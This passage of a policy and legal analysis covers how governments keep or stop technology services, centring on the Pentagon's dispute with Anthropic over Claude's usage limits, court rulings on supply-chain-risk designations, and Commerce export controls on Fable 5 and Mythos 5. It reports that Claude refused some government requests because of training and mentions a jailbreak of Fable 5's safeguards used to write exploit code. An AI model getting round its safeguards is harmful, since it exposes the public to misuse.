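The Israeli documents suggest that officials understood this conflict. *The Guardian* reported that the contract also covers foreign orders to hand over Israeli data in secret. A company under a gag order must reportedly send Israel a payment based on the telephone code of the country concerned, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is +1. Google and Amazon denied that they evade their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless. Israel would learn from such a payment that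 its data had been handed over, but the payment would not help the companies resist an order to stop the service.

A buyer's government can also pass laws that forbid companies to obey foreign orders. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions laws that the EU has listed. The Dutch government discussed using it to protect the International Criminal Court, which is in The Hague, and Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option".

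A similar dispute has already tested the statute. In 2018, shortly after the United States restored sanctions on Bank Melli Iran, Telekom Deutschland terminated the telephone and internet contracts of the bank's German branch. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a termination made to comply with the sanctions listed in the statute can be invalid, even if no American official has ordered it. If the evidence suggests that a supplier terminated a contract for this reason, the supplier has to prove otherwise. But the court also told national courts to weigh the losses the supplier might suffer. This exception could be a large one, because it most helps suppliers with the most to lose in the United States, where Telekom's group earned about half its revenue.

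Microsoft's promise to European governments that it will fight suspension orders in court is weaker than the reported Nimbus term but easier to keep. A company can lawfully challenge an order, and may win or at least delay it, but it would have to break the law to keep a promise to ignore the order. A delay would help a customer that could move its services elsewhere. Milward told MPs that Microsoft was prepared to defend its government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end", but he did not claim that it would disobey an order if it lost.

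A government buyer that wants protection from the supplier's home state could ask that state for it directly. The two governments might agree that sanctions and export controls will not interrupt listed services, or at least not without several months' notice. The home government could still break the agreement, but that would harm its diplomatic relations in a way that overriding a private contract would not.

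### Solvinity and the Dutch login system

A government that chooses a domestic supplier may still end up with a foreign one. People in the Netherlands use DigiD, the national login system, to file their taxes, claim benefits and see medical records. Logius, a government agency, runs DigiD on a platform supplied by Solvinity, a Dutch hosting company. In November 2025 Kyndryl, an American IT services firm, announced that it would buy Solvinity.

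Dutch politicians were already worried about relying on American suppliers. Khan's loss of email had raised the issue in May, according to NL Times' *Microsoft's ICC email block triggers Dutch concerns over dependence on U.S. tech* (2025). CIO Rijk's *Kamervragen betreffende de rol van Microsoft bij Amerikaanse sancties* (2025), an official briefing note, includes questions from members of parliament about American companies' market power and Dutch digital autonomy. The planned sale raised fears that the US government could demand data from Kyndryl or order the company to stop the service. A stoppage would be more visible than a demand for data, because millions of people would be unable to deal with their government online.

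A customer with a right to object to a new owner, as authorities have under Britain's Model Services Contract, can end the contract. But if Logius left before it had another platform ready, it would cause the interruption it wanted to avoid. The right is more useful in bargaining before the sale closes. The state could agree not to use it if the buyer accepted conditions, such as letting only staff in the Netherlands administer the platform and giving Logius the means to run it alone. A promise by Kyndryl to keep the service going would have the same weakness as the Nimbus term if an American order reached the parent company.

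Dutch law offers a stronger remedy. Under an investment screening act in force since 2023, the government can prohibit the purchase of certain sensitive companies or attach conditions to it. The Dutch screening office examined the Kyndryl deal, and members of parliament pressed ministers to stop it. As of January 2026, the government had not announced a decision.

Blocking a sale keeps the supplier out of American ownership but doesn't make it immune to American pressure, as ProcoliX's retreat from the ICC shows. DigiD is a far less likely target than the court, so a Dutch host would have much less reason to abandon it. Logius would be safest if it had prepared well enough to move DigiD to other machines at short notice, whoever owned Solvinity.

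## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted to keep supplying its Claude models to the US Department of War, but with two limits on their use. The government would not accept the limits and stopped using the models. This differs from the cloud and satellite disputes, in which customers feared that a supplier would withdraw. Two federal courts have since ruled on whether the government stopped lawfully, and they disagree on some of the main points.

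### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and had few complaints about it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to help bring AI into its work.

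The usage policy for defence work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might choose a target, decide that the conditions for an attack are met and launch the weapon. The department vetted the company while both limits were in place and did not treat them as a security risk at the time.

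In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let officials and contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

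An "any lawful use" clause makes the law the only limit on what the customer does with the model. Its supporters argue that an elected government should decide how its army fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier that sells the military a critical system but keeps control over its lawful uses, because commanders cannot be sure what the system will do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits, but only if officials called the company for permission at the time. An officer might not be able to wait for an answer during an operation.

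Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about ordinary Americans, so a lawful use might still be harmful. He also said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. Any supplier might make this second objection about a product it had tested. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

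Mistrust grew after an Anthropic executive asked one of the department's software contractors about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to this use of Claude, and Michael identified no step that Anthropic had taken to prevent it.

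Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defence work. Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The act gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

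The threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to provide Claude are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that the department cannot do without it. Heavy reliance on Claude would give the department more reason to worry about its supplier. But if officials feared that Anthropic would tamper with its models, forcing the company to provide them would have increased the danger.

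### How quickly agencies stopped using Claude

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

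Civilian agencies acted within days. On the same Friday, the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked access to Claude. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. By the end of the following week, Claude was no longer available at the Treasury. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to block access to Claude.

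The agencies had less time to consider alternatives. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to identify which of their tasks depended on Claude and to look for other tools. An exit plan would normally have covered both before anyone ordered them to stop using it.

The Department of War moved more slowly. On 5 March its chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. The order also applied to contractors' work for the department. Some contractors had built Claude into their own products, so they had to find every place they used it, substitute another model and check that the products still worked.

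Contractors outside defence were affected too. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. Trade associations supporting Anthropic told the court that members' contracts had been terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some members would have to redesign products they sold to the government. The government did not dispute that defence contractors had begun reassessing their reliance on Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

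It is unclear whether the Department of War met its September deadline or how much the removal cost the government. The bill for cancelled subscriptions could be much smaller than the total cost, which would include staff time spent rebuilding and retesting software.

The government also remained interested in Anthropic's models after the ban. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that by May the administration was defending the designation in court while working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats.

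### Two exclusion laws

The department sent Anthropic two letters dated 3 March, each relying on a different law. Both laws let the department exclude a supplier to protect national security, and both require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They define "supply chain risk" differently, and the differences proved important.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
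|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Agencies' information technology |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
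| Court that heard the challenge | District court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Designation set aside on 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Congress passed the first law after a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks using malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. The second law is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers more kinds of technology. Neither law gives the government control of the supplier's product. An exclusion resembles a termination that also applies to subcontracts.

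Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March while it considered the case, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. MeriTalk reported that contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts. The appeals judges called the likely harm to Anthropic "relatively contained" and did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict.

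### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin decided most of the California case in Anthropic's favour. By August the department had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is installed, or that the department tests each new version and decides when to install it. The department also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic's existing technology was being audited for malicious changes, but the department did not claim to have found any.

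The department's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Judge Lin found that this did not satisfy the first law, which is aimed at covert attacks by hostile parties, because Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in contract talks. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures. The law required him to explain to Congress which ones he had considered, and he named none in his letters. The department could have removed Claude through its ordinary purchasing powers, and Anthropic had already offered to help.

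Judge Lin further held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements. She relied partly on a memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after the president and Hegseth had announced their measures. In it, he cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Two days later, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Judge Lin thought an official who really feared sabotage would not have written that email. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first.

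The department conceded that no law authorised Hegseth to ban military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. For example, he could not lawfully order a company that made army boots to stop using Claude for its payroll.

The ruling did not require the department to keep buying from Anthropic. Anthropic won its claim that most of the agencies had exceeded their powers by ending its work, but it lost that claim against agencies that had taken only interim measures. An agency may therefore be on safer legal ground if it suspends a model while investigating than if it immediately imposes a permanent ban.

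### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the older law's narrower definition, but held that the 2018 law's definition does not require a bad motive. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic, the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. A supplier that openly designs its product to refuse certain tasks can therefore meet the definition, even if it has good reasons for doing so.

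The majority was more concerned about training than about a kill switch. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles and to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. Claude had already refused requests from government users more than once. Anthropic can't change an installed copy, but it shapes every new version, and the majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

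Suppose the department installs a Claude model in March and Anthropic offers a much better one in September. The March model will still work as before. But if the September model refuses a task that the March model performed, the department will have to choose between keeping the less capable model and accepting the refusal. Testing will probably reveal the refusal before the new model goes into service, but the department will still lack a new model that performs the task.

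This is a good reason for the government to worry about depending on one developer, but a weaker reason for treating Anthropic differently from the others, since all developers shape their models through training. At the oral argument in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, which would describe a competitor's model equally well. The government also told the California court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of what its contract allowed. If so, signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed the danger.

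The majority answered that the department could distinguish between suppliers by the terms they accepted. The department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, and the statute did not require it to examine every possible use of Claude by every main contractor before excluding the company entirely. The judges also gave considerable weight to the question about the military operation, which they said had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Judge Lin had given it little weight, because Amodei had said the company did not object and nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop the operation.

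The courts also disagreed about notice and free speech. The majority accepted that the department needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. The department sent its supporting documents on 19 March and rejected the company's response on 3 June, so the majority considered any error in the timing harmless. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the refused contract term, not Anthropic's views on AI safety.

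Some evidence supports each account of the government's motive. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's account. His announcement and Michael's memo attacked Anthropic's attitude, which supports Judge Lin's. Officials may well have had both motives. Judge Lin required the government to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly, and the continuing negotiations made that hard to prove.

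### Judge Henderson's dissent and the next appeal

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have read the 2018 law more narrowly. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion by deception, because the definition lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

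She also warned that, under the majority's reading, a company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. A supplier would have little bargaining power if it could lose all its defence work, including work for other contractors, for refusing one contract.

The majority's reading could cover many other products. Commercial software often contains limits that the supplier can enforce, and a supplier that runs its own filters on a hosted service can block a request more directly than Anthropic can with an installed model. The law still requires a national security reason and a finding that milder measures would not work, but these requirements may not protect suppliers much if judges defer to the secretary on both.

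On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed earlier rulings that favoured the executive. Separately, the government has appealed against Judge Lin's March order, but that appeal was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

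Judge Lin set aside the designation under the older law, but the exclusion under the 2018 law stands for now. The department and its contractors therefore cannot use Claude in the department's information systems.

### The replacement suppliers

The department could turn to other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many suppliers had never raised its concerns and would never have a veto over the department. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because he heads a rival company.

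In May 2026 the department reached agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, to use AI on its classified networks. If these agreements are contracts for AI services, Hegseth's January order would require them to include "any lawful use" wording. It is unclear what other control terms they contain, for example whether a company must keep an existing model available during a dispute.

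Having several suppliers limits the damage if one refuses to allow a use or goes out of business. This helps less if all of them object to the same use, or if only one has a model good enough for the task. As the 180-day removal period suggests, switching also takes time, because a new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

The "any lawful use" clause only stops a supplier from relying on its usage policy to forbid a lawful operation. It does not by itself make the model capable of the task, oblige the supplier to train the model to stop refusing, or guarantee a next version. For a hosted service such as OpenAI's, where the supplier controls the filters, the department would also need a term stating who decides when a filter has blocked too much.

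### Stopping the service and keeping it

As Lawfare argues, the government needed only its ordinary procurement powers to stop using Claude. The department said it needed an exclusion order to reach subcontractors, because ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not remove Claude from other companies' products. Judge Lin replied that this reason did not appear in Michael's memo and that ordinary procurement rules can deal with subcontractors too. The suspension right in the General Services Administration's new clause gives civilian agencies a simpler way to do this in future contracts.

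The government was in a much weaker position if it wanted to keep using Claude without Anthropic's two limits. None of the agreements described in the court's record gave it that right. A step-in right would have added little, because the department and its contractors already ran the installed models. They needed permission for the two forbidden uses, and a right to run a service does not automatically change what its licence allows.

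The installed copies could not report breaches of the usage policy to Anthropic, so the department could perhaps have ignored the limits in secret. But the companies that ran the platforms had agreed to the policy, and by breaching it they would have risked a lawsuit and the loss of future models. Claude might also have refused some tasks because of its training.

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned any contract term as the basis for even the six-month transition. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue its services, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Amodei had already offered to help with a transition, so the threat may have been unnecessary. A less co-operative supplier might have withheld technical support as soon as the dispute began, and the department would have had to go to court to find out whether it could compel that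 support.

A contract could have provided for the transition by requiring six months of support at an agreed price and letting the department keep using installed copies during that time, within the existing limits. Anthropic would probably have accepted such a term, given what Amodei offered. It would have protected the operations that already relied on Claude, but it would not have let the department use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government would have needed a power outside the contract to obtain those uses from an unwilling supplier, which is why Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act.

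## Emergency powers in law that stand behind the contract

A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and a supplier can refuse terms it dislikes, but a statute binds companies without their agreement. A government with a suitable statute can therefore give orders directly to a model's developer, even if it buys the model through a contractor. The government can also make disobeying those orders a crime, whereas a company that breaks a contract normally just owes money.

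Despite this reach, statutory powers give officials less freedom than a contract can. The parties to a contract can agree on almost any trigger for a step-in, but a minister can use a statutory power only for the purposes the legislature chose. A court can set aside an order that goes further, as happened under one of the exclusion laws used against Anthropic. The legislature can also narrow the power or let it expire.

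### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The US Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I of the Act lets the government put defence work ahead of a company's other work. The government uses this power routinely. According to Baker Donelson's *The Defense Production Act*, agencies issue millions of "rated" orders, which carry this priority.

Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a priority order works as follows:

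1. The agency marks the order with a rating, which is DX for the most urgent programmes and DO for the rest, and gives a delivery date.
2. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must normally accept. If it cannot meet the date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet.
3. The supplier rearranges its work as far as necessary to deliver on time. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before ordinary ones.
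4. The supplier places rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs, so the priority passes down the chain.
5. If the parties disagree, either can ask the Commerce Department to step in and issue directions.

A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000. If a company obeys, the Act protects it from damages claims by customers whose orders it delayed as a result. The company may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one.

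Suppose an AI developer can serve 100,000 requests a minute and has promised 90,000 of them to private customers. If the Pentagon places a rated order for 30,000, the developer must supply its spare 10,000 and take the other 20,000 from its private customers. This priority would help a great deal in a shortage of computing power, but not much against a developer that has plenty of capacity and objects to what the Pentagon wants to do with it.

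Title I also gives the president broader powers to require a company to accept a contract and to "allocate" materials, services and facilities. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites research by James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that the government has barely used allocation since.

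The Act originally allowed the government to take a company's property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog. Officials can still tell a developer whom to serve first, but they cannot use this Act to seize its data centre or model weights.

### An Act with an expiry date

Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, as it has done more than 50 times. They lapsed in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating.

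Congress later extended the powers to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In October his administration turned to the Act again, this time to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). The powers were therefore still in force in early December 2026 but due to expire within days.

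A longer renewal might come with new limits. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill, H.R. 7688, that would extend the Act to 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that under the bill the president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. He can now use it whenever he considers an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", although he must also find that a material is scarce and essential before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. The new limit may be weak, since the president would still decide when to declare a national emergency.

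### Could the Act remove a model's limits?

In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, but the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the same week, according to Lawfare. No court has therefore ruled on whether the Act would have allowed this use. The answer depends on whether the government wants a different model or the same model on different terms.

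If the Pentagon ordered Claude without the two limits in Anthropic's usage policy, the government would argue that this was the product Anthropic already sold, with the same weights and abilities, and that only the terms had changed. Anthropic would argue that the limits were part of the product and that it sold Claude to no one without them.

The regulations give Anthropic some help, because a company may reject a rated order for a service it does not perform or from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can order the company to accept in either case. The government could also rely on allocation, which the president may carry out "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks this broad wording favors the government.

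The Act's past use supports Anthropic's position. Dodge, an expert interviewed by Courthouse News, said the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to force a company to produce something it considered unsafe. Such an order could still be lawful, but judges might be reluctant to find so large a power in wording that has hardly been used in 70 years. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes, and it struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs partly for this reason.

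An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and Baker argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply products they do not ordinarily make. Some agencies have taken the opposite view. The government's best answer is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item.

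The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the FBI that power. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in other laws, so the government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could also object on free speech grounds, arguing that training a model involves editorial choices and that the order would force it to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether training counts as speech.

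Even if the government won, it would have trouble enforcing the order, because a court can tell whether a company has delivered a file but could hardly tell whether a reluctant research team had done its best. An ordinary priority order avoids this difficulty, but it would get the Pentagon only the model that Anthropic sells, which would still refuse some requests.

A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest and ask a court to block it at once, since refusal could be a crime. Rozenshtein also points out that a threat may be enough. If the company complies to avoid a trial, no court decides whether the government had the power.

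### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government did use a statutory power against Anthropic that June, to stop a service rather than obtain one. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

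Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, described this as the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off every American customer from both models, within hours and without warning.

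Accounts of the reason differ. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. It understood the real concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards, and said the example it had seen found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, traces the jailbreak to researchers at Amazon, who had also used the model to produce code that exploited the flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

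These accounts are compatible, because a jailbreak could have alarmed officials, who then chose foreign intelligence as their legal ground. But that ground fits the order badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while his order applied to all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model is an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question never receives the weights or the code, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department might respond that a foreign laboratory can ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court little to decide.

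The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). Anthropic's foreign employees regained access at the same time (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (letter quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

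In return, Anthropic committed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for releasing current and future models. According to Spencer Fane, it also agreed to give the government access to its most capable models before release, quickly share information about jailbreaks, reserve computing power for joint research and help write a security standard for the industry. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. A government buyer might have negotiated several of these commitments in a contract, but here the government obtained them as a regulator, and they apply to models it may never buy.

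### Were there criteria for restoring the controls?

Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's lawyers object that the letter defines no criteria for doing so, guarantees no process and sets no standard for the rest of the industry.

Lutnick named two occasions for acting, so the criticism is slightly too strong if it means that he gave no grounds. But neither Anthropic nor its customers could use either occasion as a test in advance. Circumstances always change, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed, so a hospital that depends on Fable 5 can't tell whether Anthropic is close to breaching them.

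Other public sources do not fill the gap. An executive order gave officials until 1 August to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", but no framework had been publicly confirmed by then. On 3 August five senators asked the administration what standard it used, who made the decision and how a company could challenge it. Their letter, Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), describes the settlement as negotiated "outside of public view". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

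The administration may have secret criteria, and it could defend keeping them secret. A published threshold might show attackers what to aim for, and nobody can list every dangerous thing a new model might do. The administration could also point to the General Services Administration's clause, which lets agencies suspend a model at any time without giving a reason. But a customer that stops using a product mainly affects itself, while the June order stopped everyone else from using it. The government could also have kept the technical details secret and still published who decides, how soon the company gets a hearing and how long an order lasts before it needs renewal.

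The courts are a weaker check here than in the exclusion cases because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from most of the ordinary American rules for public consultation and judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. In practice, the outcome depended on whether Lutnick was satisfied. "They've done what we asked," he said of Anthropic in September, in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Other developers had evidently understood that the government could act against them too. On 26 June OpenAI had limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the government and without any published order.

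On its main point, then, the criticism is right. Nothing public would let an outsider predict when the controls might return.

### British Steel: a plant within reach

Governments can use export controls to stop a service but not to keep one running. In April 2025, Britain took the power to keep steelworks running. The Chinese company Jingye owned British Steel, whose Scunthorpe works had the country's last two blast furnaces. Jingye said it was losing about £700,000 a day, and it stopped buying the coking coal and iron ore the furnaces needed. A blast furnace that goes cold may never work again, so the government had perhaps a few weeks to act.

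Ministers had no contract with a step-in clause, because British Steel was not their supplier. They recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April, and it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 the same day. The Act lets ministers direct how a steel company uses its plant if the plant is at risk of closing and they think keeping it in use is in the public interest. If the company does not comply, officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and take control of the plant. Anyone who disobeys a direction without a reasonable excuse risks two years in prison. The Act left Jingye as the owner and set no end date for the powers.

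The furnaces stayed lit. The works had most of the conditions that helped at Birmingham prison, because the plant could not move and the workforce wanted it to keep running. The government lacked the raw materials, which came from abroad, but it could afford to buy them from other companies. By the end of 2025 it had spent more than £200 million on the works.

Parliament could replace an unwilling owner because everything the owner withheld was for sale elsewhere. But if a developer withheld a frontier model's weights, a British minister could not buy the same weights from another supplier, and a different model would need new tests before anyone relied on it.

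### Nexperia: half a company out of reach

In the same year, the Dutch government used emergency powers over a company that lay partly outside its borders. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, made simple chips in very large numbers, many of them for cars. On 30 September 2025 the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He feared that Nexperia's management would move its technology and production out of Europe.

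For up to a year, his order barred Nexperia from moving assets or replacing senior staff without permission, and it let the minister block or reverse decisions he thought would harm the company's future in Europe. The state did not become the owner or put officials in the factories, and production could carry on as usual. Separately, a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech.

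Nexperia made most of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips, in Germany and Britain, but sent about 70% of its European output to China to be cut up and packaged. On 4 October the Chinese government barred Nexperia's Chinese factory from exporting its products. The factory's managers then told staff they did not have to follow instructions from the Netherlands. Later that month, head office stopped sending wafers to the factory, saying it had not paid. Carmakers began to run short, and Honda cut production in North America.

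Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after China began allowing some exports again. The two halves of the company were still in dispute, and the court's suspension of Zhang stayed in place.

The Dutch order achieved what it legally could by stopping the head office from moving assets away. It failed to protect the supply of chips because the last stage of production took place in China, whose government opposed the order. A stronger Dutch law would not have helped, because Dutch officials could not have enforced it at the factory in Dongguan. The Dutch government also had less time than it thought. China banned exports four days after the order was issued and more than a week before the Dutch government announced the order.

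Most governments that rent a frontier model would be closer to the Dutch position than the British one. A European state could take control of a data centre on its own territory, but an American developer's engineers, its training systems and the next version of the model would still be in the United States. The developer might refuse to help, or its own government might forbid it from helping, as the June export controls show. Many of these assets are on American soil, so the US government would be limited more by law than by geography.

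### The EU's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. Providers of models that were already on the market when those duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

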